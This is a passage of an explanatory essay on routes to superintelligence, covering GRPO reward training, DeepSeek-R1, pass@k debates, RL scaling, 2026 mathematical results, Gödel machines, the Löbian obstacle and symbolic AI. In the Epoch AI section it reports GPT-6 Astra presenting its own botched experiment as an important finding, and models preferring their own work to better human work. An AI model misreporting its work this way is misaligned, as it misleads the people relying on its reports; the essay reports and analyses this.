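Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. Right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0.

- The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
- Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73.
- Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage. Gradient descent makes the tokens of the two right answers more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely. A limit on each update keeps the change small. With a typical limit of 20%, if a token in a right answer had a probability of 0.30, it stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.36.

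If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is +2.65, so GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO also reinforces every part of a right answer, including any useless detours. Only averaging over many answers can separate the detours from the useful steps.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

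DeepSeek published one of the clearest tests of this training in January 2025, in its paper *DeepSeek-R1*. To make R1-Zero, the company applied GRPO to a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model kept its reasoning separate from its answer. During training, the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek did not directly reward these habits.

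R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand readable solutions, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. The company also tried two ways to improve a smaller model, Qwen-32B. The table gives scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students.

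| Model | Training after pretraining | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 71.0% |
| R1 | Worked solutions and reinforcement learning | 79.8% |
| Qwen-32B, first version | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |
| Qwen-32B, second version | Imitation of R1's answers | 72.6% |

When DeepSeek took R1-Zero's most common answer out of 64 attempts, the score rose to 86.7%. R1 earned a higher rating than 96% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces.

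The first two rows show a very large gain from reward alone. But in the last two, the smaller model learned much more from a stronger model's answers than from its own trial and error. This suggests that the results of reward training depend heavily on the starting model.

### Does reward training create new abilities?

DeepSeek's results leave open whether reinforcement learning taught the model new mathematics or made it use what it already knew more reliably. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, then

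pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.98^256) of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. So a model that nearly always fails a problem may still be able to solve it in this sense.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems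 solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Reward training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and training raises the success rate on one to 90% but lowers it on the other to zero. Average pass@1 then rises from 2% to 45%, and average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

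Yue and colleagues also found that the original models assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that the original model limits what current reward training can achieve. Imitating a stronger model's solutions did raise pass@k at every k they tested, which fits DeepSeek's result with Qwen-32B.

Lucky guesses are one reason for caution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution from the original model for 24 of 25 questions on an easier benchmark, and for five of the six AIME questions they could judge. Pure luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the sample is small.

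*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards implicitly incentivizes correct reasoning in base LLMs* (Xumeng Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Under this stricter grading, the trained model outperformed the base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts tested. The result depends on how well the grading model detects bad reasoning, but it suggests that ordinary pass@k overstates the reasoning ability of base models.

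Other experiments changed how models were trained. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. On some puzzles, the trained model often succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught a model a set of invented operations on text, then rewarded it for combining two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two. Because the operations were invented, it could hardly have memorised the combinations in pretraining.

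GRPO's need for at least one success helps to explain why results differ. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer, so ordinary training almost never reinforces it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training in order of difficulty can extend the range of problems a model can solve, because practice on easier problems makes success on harder ones more common. Yue and colleagues suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment as ways past the limit they found. Their result is best read as a finding about relatively short training runs on small models in 2025, and it doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

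The distinction between ability and reliability also matters less as tasks get longer. If a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. A second model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds more than a third of the time. Someone who counts only new kinds of step would find no new ability in the second model, yet only the second can realistically produce the proof. A checker that caught each error immediately would let the first model retry and close much of the gap, but many research tasks have no such checker.

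### How the gains grow with computing power

Supporters of scaling need reward training to keep paying off as developers spend more on it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study this. They found that performance R follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C the computing power used for training, and C_mid the amount at which the model has made half its possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. For example, with a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, ten times C_mid brings the score to 56%, and another tenfold increase adds only about three points.

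A fixed training recipe therefore runs into diminishing returns, although larger models and longer reasoning raised the ceiling in these experiments. The results partly support both camps, since more reinforcement learning on the same model eventually stops helping, but more pretraining and better methods can make further reinforcement learning worthwhile.

The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), which used charts that OpenAI had published for o1. A model can improve through more reinforcement learning or by reasoning for longer when it answers. Ord estimated that matching the benefit of 100 times more computing for reasoning would take about 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning. But the charts cover one family of models on one competition, and better training methods could change this ratio.

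### Mathematics and physics in late 2026

By late 2026, these systems had gone far beyond competition problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, places all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function on a single line, which determines how closely the prime numbers keep to their average distribution. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but the attempt raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

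The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent proof checkers had accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further checks, which also covered a more general form of the hypothesis. The Lean version is complete, but mathematicians are still working out how to explain the argument. Rubinstein's 265-page guide leaves thirteen of the argument's steps unproved in ordinary mathematical language.

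Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid efficiently. The proofs establish that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a question open since the late 1970s.

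*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests ordinary research skills more broadly, using 50 unpublished physics calculations collected from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. One is to calculate how long a certain model of a black hole takes to reach a turning point in its release of information, which requires adapting equations from five dimensions to four and solving them numerically. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 right for an average of under $3 each. In several cases the graders first marked its answer wrong, then found errors in the experts' solutions. It still solved 46 without web access, which suggests that it has memorised much of the literature.

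Most of these problems extend known techniques. Physicists also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and replace a question that proves too hard with a related one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues found current agents weak at both, judging from their own experience rather than measurement. They note that autonomous agents have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, unlike in mathematics.

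These achievements are strong evidence for the present method as a whole. A mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis after the whole field had failed to do so for 167 years. In this one domain, that is the kind of lead over groups of experts that Genewein and colleagues require of a superintelligence. But nobody outside the companies can tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Human guidance also mattered, at least for the Riemann proof. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge, who guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

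### Epoch AI's workplace test

The same generation of models does worse at everyday research work. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

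A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, because the part it missed may be the hardest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In general, the systems did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

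Newer models still fell short of the employee standard in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

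This pattern is consistent with verifiable rewards producing the most skill where a computer can check the answer, but it doesn't prove that cause, since clear tasks are also easier for other reasons. The test is also small and reflects one organisation's standards. Progress is quick, and Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, reached a similar overall verdict from using Fable 5.2. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, with gaps that are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe.

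The hardest problem here for the scaling view may be that models judge their own work poorly. Developers can extend reward training to open-ended tasks by having a model grade answers against a checklist, as Anisha Gunjal and colleagues did for medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). But if the grader scores plausible work above better work, training will reinforce plausibility over quality, which is the same problem reward models have, with an AI in place of the human rater.

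### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton thinks the method has a deeper fault than poor grading. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to predict what will happen. He does not consider predicting the next word a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. In normal use, the model also gets no feedback from the world when what it just said was wrong. Because no action is right or wrong without a goal, Sutton also rejects the idea that pretraining gives a model useful prior knowledge to build on through experience.

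The objection about goals applies to pretraining but much less to the reinforcement learning that follows. There, a model acts, gets a result and changes its policy, and a proof that Lean rejects is wrong whatever people think of it. Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case, because facts about the physical world have to come from observation. This distinction is fair and fits the difference between the recent records in mathematics and physics. But like Silver's flat-Earth example, it is a weaker objection to a model that can train on its own measurements.

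Text also contains a lot of information about what happens in the world. A scientific paper describes an experiment and then its result, so a model that predicts the result is predicting what happened as well as how people write. In a 2022 experiment described in Transformer, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. But in a later study, a model that predicted New York driving directions almost perfectly had an internal map full of impossible routes. Learning to predict accurately can evidently give a system a model of the world, but that model may still be a poor one.

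Patel replied in a later essay that imitation and reinforcement learning work together, because pretraining makes a model competent enough to earn some reward, and reward then improves it. DeepSeek's results support this. R1-Zero began with a pretrained model that already solved 15.6% of the competition problems, and without those successes GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce. Text alone has clearly worked as a starting point for learning mathematics, though Sutton may be right that it is a poor foundation for learning about the world.

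Sutton's point about learning on the job is harder to answer. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so a model that spends a month on a project can keep notes and reread them, but its weights don't change. Its developers can train the next version on records of the work, so the weights eventually reflect that experience, though only when a new version is released and only in the form the developers select. A model that learns this way would have trouble with any job that takes years to learn.

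## Seed AI that changes itself only on proof

A seed AI would design and train its own new versions, work that developers do for language models. A proof-based seed AI would make only the changes that it had proved acceptable. Supporters argue that testing cannot make a long chain of changes safe, because the small risks at each step add up. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine specifies such a design precisely, but nobody has built one that usefully improves itself. The main obstacles are the computation needed to find proofs and a theorem of logic that makes it hard for a machine to approve a successor that reasons as it does.

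### The intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to a 1965 essay by the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, points out that Good had no algorithm for this.

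Good's conclusion also depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If every version is 10% better than the last, 50 rewrites make the machine about 117 times as good as the original. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the machine never gets more than about 21% better than the original.

Yudkowsky's seed AI could start out much weaker than Good's machine. Yudkowsky did not require proof at first, but he later wanted it, mainly because a system that rewrites itself many times needs an extremely small chance of serious error at each step. He gave this reason in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded.

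Suppose each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a lasting error. The chance of avoiding all such errors is 37% after 1,000 rewrites and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. For a 99% chance of making a million rewrites without such an error, the risk per rewrite must be about 1 in 100 million. Supporting a figure that low by testing alone would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

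This calculation assumes that the errors last. A later version can fix a bug that slows it down. An error in the machine's goals is more serious, because later versions would judge every change by the wrong goals and would have no reason to restore the old ones. Proof could prevent such errors only if its assumptions are right. One false axiom could spoil every rewrite, and further proofs from the same axiom might never reveal it.

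### How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share a computer. The solver deals with the outside world, and its first version can be any ordinary method. The proof searcher looks for better code to replace any part of the software, including itself. It reasons from axioms that the builders supply:

- **Hardware axioms** describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory.
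- **Reward axioms** give the cost of each computation and action, and the value of each input that counts as a reward or punishment.
- **Environment axioms** limit how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. They can be as weak as "some computable process produces the inputs" or as strong as a complete forecast.
- **Initial state axioms** describe what the memory contained at the start, including the machine's own code. This is not circular, since a program can include instructions for printing itself.
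- **Utility axioms** define what the machine should maximise, usually its expected total reward.

The builders also supply the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, so the machine can prove statements about an uncertain world. Schmidhuber's example is a theorem that a certain input will arrive within about 15,600 steps with a probability above 99.8%.

The search for a rewrite has three steps:

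1. The searcher runs a small program called a proof technique, which writes a candidate rewrite into memory and builds a proof line by line. Only six instructions can affect the proof, and none of them can add an invalid line.
2. One of these instructions checks whether the latest line is a target theorem, which has the form

   u(switch = 1 at time t₁) > u(switch = 0 at time t₁)

Here u is the expected utility from time t₁ onwards. Setting the switch to 1 starts the rewrite, and leaving it at 0 lets the present program continue.
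3. If the latest line is a target theorem and t₁ has not passed, the machine sets the switch to 1. The rewrite can then replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the theorem and making the switch take time. The proof only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time needed to change it.

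Another of the six instructions turns the current contents of part of the memory into a theorem. This lets the machine reason from what it observes as well as from its axioms, which is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. Reading the machine's own working memory may change the contents, so the instruction first checks for this and does nothing if they might change.

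In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the largest possible reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly, but the solver begins with a very long calculation that earns nothing, like the set-up phase of the computable version of AIXI. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the calculation and start pressing the lever.

### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's central theorem is that any rewrite the machine makes in this way is globally optimal. More exactly, if the axioms are consistent, then for any utility function they can express, starting the rewrite now has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one.

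The proof is short. If the switch stays at 0, the present program keeps running and searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of every rewrite that the searcher might find later. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

Suppose the machine would earn a total of 100 if it never changed. One candidate rewrite would raise this to 110 by deleting the proof searcher to free memory. If the searcher would otherwise find a rewrite that brings the total to 150, then waiting is worth 150. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, so the machine keeps searching.

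The same reasoning applies when the machine changes how it rewrites itself. A proof that a rewrite is worthwhile must account for everything the new program would do, including any later rewrites it would make, so the machine doesn't need a second program to supervise the first, or a third to supervise the second.

A rewrite is "optimal" under the theorem only in comparison with what the present searcher would find, not with every possible program, so a machine with a poor searcher could adopt a mediocre rewrite and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Its argument needs the axioms to be sound, meaning that everything they prove is true. Assuming only that they are consistent is too weak, because consistent axioms can still be false.

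Another limit comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, and that a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some real improvements. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), no universal procedure can certify improvements. Schmidhuber argues that people cannot do much either when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof. However, engineers regularly adopt changes that they have tested but cannot prove useful.

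*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the theorem's guarantee to a scheme in which a program improves itself by examining a simulation of itself. The scheme's axioms and utility function come from outside, so its builders would still have to describe the world and the goal formally.

### The cost of finding a proof

The searcher cannot know in advance which proof technique will work, so it divides its time among all of them and gives more to the short ones. If the programming language has K instructions, a technique w that is l instructions long has the prior probability

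P(w) = K^(−l)

and gets about that share of the total time. If the technique needs f steps to produce its proof, the whole search takes roughly

f / P(w) = f · K^l

steps. The table shows the cost for a language with ten instructions and a proof that takes a million steps to produce. It assumes a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers.

| Length of the proof technique | Prior probability | Steps in the search | Time |
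|---|---|---|---|
| 10 instructions | 10^−10 | 10^16 | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 instructions | 10^−20 | 10^26 | About 3 years |
| 30 instructions | 10^−30 | 10^36 | About 32 billion years |

The last figure is more than twice the age of the universe, and 30 instructions would be very short for a program that proves something useful about a whole computer and its surroundings. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a computer a thousand times faster could handle programs only three instructions longer in the same time.

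Schmidhuber nevertheless describes the search as having an optimal order of complexity, because the factor 1/P(w) stays the same as the problems get harder. He criticises earlier methods for hiding such constant factors, which he puts at far more than 10^1000. He thinks the Gödel machine can escape them by rewriting its own searcher, but the original searcher must find the first useful rewrite. Builders could make this easier by adding helpful theorems as axioms. The searcher can also spend half its time on variations of techniques that have already worked, though this helps only after the first success.

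Better guesses would help much more than faster hardware. If a trained model gave each correct instruction a probability of one half instead of one tenth, the search for the 30-instruction technique would fall to about 10^15 steps, which would take the same computer a thousandth of a second, plus the time needed to run the model. The language models that now prove major theorems in Lean also rely on learned guesses about what to try next, so the length of the search is a weaker objection than it was in 2003. However, the Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement that mathematicians agreed on long ago. A target theorem about a robot or a research laboratory would first need a formal description of its environment, and it is unclear who could write one.

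### Steunebrink's work on an implementation

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, worked with him on building a Gödel machine. By 2011 they had a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could run self-rewriting code, and had described several ways to organise the proof search. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink explained how the system, called Sleight, worked.

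A program in Sleight can inspect and change its own code, its variables and its list of unfinished operations while it runs. Sleight divides all computation into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gives a program about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. A program can break itself but cannot crash the virtual machine. Sleight can also run the solver and the proof searcher side by side. A scheduler divides time between them, and the searcher can rewrite the scheduler too.

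Steunebrink considered the problem of access solved, but the proofs still needed work. He was still writing out Sleight's rules in a form that a Sleight program could reason about. Existing theorem provers are also designed for reasoning about things that stay fixed, whereas a Gödel machine has to reason about running code that includes the prover itself. No one seems to have built a complete Gödel machine since.

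Steunebrink doubted that anyone could start such a program and simply wait for superintelligence. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time with a growing AI, testing it occasionally and correcting it if necessary, much as they do with children. He was also helping to develop a separate system meant to grow stably from a seed program. Some later projects named after Gödel don't require proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead, and *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes accepting a change when there is enough statistical evidence that it helps.

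### Löb's theorem

Steunebrink mentioned one possible obstacle that more computing power would not remove. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about what a formal system can establish about its own proofs. Let T be such a system, for example the standard axioms of set theory, and write □φ for "T can prove the statement φ". It seems natural that T should be able to prove □φ → φ for every φ, meaning that if a statement has a proof, it is true. Löb showed that T can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway:

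If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T can prove L, then φ", and Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T can also prove each of these lines:

1. □L → □(□L → φ), because L is equivalent to □L → φ.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), because whatever follows by modus ponens from provable statements is provable.
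3. □L → □□L, because T can verify its own proofs.
4. □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because line 5 is equivalent to L.
7. □L, because line 6 completes a proof of L.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only if it can also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent T can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

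### Why a parent cannot approve its child

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff saw that Löb's theorem causes a problem for a machine that requires proof before it builds a successor, and they called this problem the Löbian obstacle. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares analyzed the obstacle in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, using an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and takes a different action only if it has a proof in the theory T that the action is at least as good as the default.

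Suppose this agent, the parent, considers replacing itself with a child that is better at finding proofs. The child follows the same rule, with the same T and the same default. To approve it, the parent would have to argue as follows:

1. By reading the child's code, the parent proves that the child will take the default action unless it finds a proof in T that another action is at least as good.
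2. So whatever the child does, either it is the default or T can prove that it is at least as good as the default.
3. The parent needs a stronger result: whatever the child does really is at least as good as the default.
4. To get from step 2 to step 3, the parent must prove □φ → φ in T for every action the child might take, where φ is "this action is at least as good as the default".
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it can already prove φ for each of those actions. The parent would have to prove that no available action is worse than the default, which is normally false.

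The argument therefore fails at step 4, even though the child follows the same rule as the parent. The human designers can accept the rule because they believe that T proves only true statements, but the parent cannot prove this in T.

The parent could avoid step 4 by working out in advance what the child would do in every situation. But then the child could never do anything the parent had not already thought of, and there would be little reason to build it. Schmidhuber's lever example works because the new program only presses a lever, so the machine can predict its whole future and can also prove that the old program would waste time first. A seed AI, however, has to approve successors that keep reasoning and rewriting themselves.

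Fallenstein and Soares describe a further difficulty for Gödel machines. The standard target theorem requires a rewrite to be strictly better than continuing with the present program. But the machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, and anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms. It therefore cannot prove that its present program won't later find a faulty proof that leads it to the best possible action, so in general it cannot prove that a rewrite would do better. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, since it concerns only rewrites that the machine has proved worthwhile, but there may be far fewer of these than his examples suggest.

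Restricting the machine to short proofs would not be enough to avoid the difficulty, because Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in 2016. The difficulty also affects other models of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to describe rational agents, become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. It proposed two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

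### The procrastination paradox

Adding an axiom to T that whatever T proves is true would not solve the problem, because by Löb's theorem T could then prove every statement, including false ones. Fallenstein and Soares use a simple story to show how an agent with this axiom could go wrong.

The agent's goal is for someone or something to eventually press a button. Each minute, the agent can press the button or wait with its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, then in the next minute it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is still fine. Because it accepts its own future proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it waits. A minute later it is in the same position and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button.

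Without the extra axiom, the agent cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle is useful here because it stops an agent from leaving an action to future versions that would also put it off. Any remedy has to let agents trust their successors without bringing this paradox back. Switching from proofs to probabilities does not automatically achieve this. Fallenstein found almost the same paradox in a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed in 2013.

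### Chains of weaker and stronger theories

The simplest way past the obstacle is to give each child weaker axioms than its parent. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a child that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axiom that whatever T₆ proves is true. That child can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and cannot approve another.

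A designer could start at a trillion instead of seven, so the limit on the number of rewrites may not matter much in practice. The greater drawback is that each child can prove less than its parent, whereas a seed AI should get better at reasoning with each generation.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could approve an endless series of successors as strong as themselves. They called these tiling agents, because each one repeats the pattern of the last. They found two constructions that technically achieve this. One uses an infinite series of theories. Theory number n has an axiom saying that whatever the next theory proves is true, provided that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. The first theory can prove that this condition holds for any particular number but not for all numbers at once, so it cannot apply the axiom to itself. However, it also proves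 that some number does encode such a proof. An agent that used this theory would therefore believe that set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes.

In the other construction, the axioms contain an unspecified number κ, and the agent proves only that its successors will behave well for κ more steps. A designer can choose κ to be as large as necessary, but the agent has no information about κ, and it is hard to see what it would mean for the agent to plan on the belief that its successors will behave well for κ steps.

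Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising series, in which every theory proves only true statements. An agent using any theory in the series can accept the next one's conclusions if they have the form "at every time t, condition C holds", where a computer can check C for any given t. For example, C could be "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". No theory in the series has to be the last, so the agent can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

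Claims about total reward can take this form too, if later rewards count for less. If rewards are at most 1 and have weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, everything after the first ten steps adds less than 0.002. An agent can therefore compare two plans by adding up a finite number of steps and allowing for the remainder. The restriction also excludes the claim behind the procrastination paradox, "The button will eventually get pressed", because finding the button unpressed at any one moment does not refute it.

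The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed a different kind of restriction in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Weaver's agents reason about which statements they are entitled to assert, and the second agent may think but not act. The first agent then only has to decide whether to accept the second one's conclusions, which Weaver's system can handle. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean permanently preventing the machine from changing some of its code. This might be a sensible safeguard, but the machine could never improve that code, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software.

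### Logical induction

MIRI's most important later result uses probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities as it computes. For example, it might assign a 10% probability to the claim that a certain distant digit of π is 7 until it has had time to calculate the digit.

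The standard that the program must meet treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. No efficiently computable trading strategy may make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss. If the program kept pricing tickets at 0.30 for statements of a recognisable kind that always turned out to be true, a trader could gain 0.70 on every ticket, so the program has to correct its prices eventually.

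A program that meets this standard learns to trust its future beliefs. Assuming that it will give a statement a probability of at least 90% tomorrow, it gives the statement roughly 90% or more today. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the trust is approximate and concerns probabilities rather than proofs. This result is the best evidence that a reasoner can have good reason to trust its own later conclusions. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantees also cover only what the program believes, not when an agent should hand control to a successor.

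### What remains unsolved

In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares wrote that finding a fully satisfying solution was an open problem, and it still is. A proof-based seed AI would have to approve successors at least as capable as itself, for any goal its builders might give it, with limited computing power and incomplete knowledge of the world. Its builders would also have to express the goal as a formula, and none of these results helps them do that.

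Fallenstein and Soares did not expect a real AI to run entirely on formal logic, which they considered a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They thought it natural for reasoning about source code, and expected a self-improving AI to use some form of it wherever it needed very high confidence in a particular property of its next version. This role is more modest than the Gödel machine's and much more plausible. For example, a system might prove that a new version cannot exceed its memory limit or switch off its monitoring program, and use tests to find out whether it is more intelligent.

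MIRI no longer pursues this research. It parted with the team that did it in 2024 and now works mainly on policy and public communication, including a campaign for an international halt to superintelligence development. Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, has continued to work independently on tiling agents.

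## Symbolic AI built from explicit rules and knowledge

Symbolic AI applies formal reasoning to the world in general, not only to a program's own code. Its founders expected that a machine with enough explicit knowledge and good enough methods for working out the consequences would become generally intelligent. The approach dominated AI research from the 1950s to the 1980s and produced programs that matched specialists in narrow fields. The Cyc project, the longest attempt to extend the approach to everything people know, has not reached general intelligence in four decades.

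### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In a physical symbol system, as Newell and Simon defined it, symbols are physical patterns, such as charges in a computer's memory, which the machine joins into expressions. An expression *designates* an object if the machine can use it to affect the object, or to behave in a way that depends on the object. If an expression designates a process, the machine can *interpret* the expression by carrying out that process.

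Newell and Simon hypothesised that physical symbol systems have the "sufficient" means for general intelligence, meaning that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show it. By general intelligence they meant intelligence with the same scope as human action, so the hypothesis does not imply superintelligence. That conclusion requires the further assumption that a human-level symbol system would gain a lot from more speed, memory and knowledge.

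They offered three kinds of evidence: programs had solved puzzles, played games and proved theorems; symbolic models explained how people solve problems; and no other theory of intelligence was specific enough to compete. The third point has weakened most since then, because neural networks are now a detailed and very successful rival.

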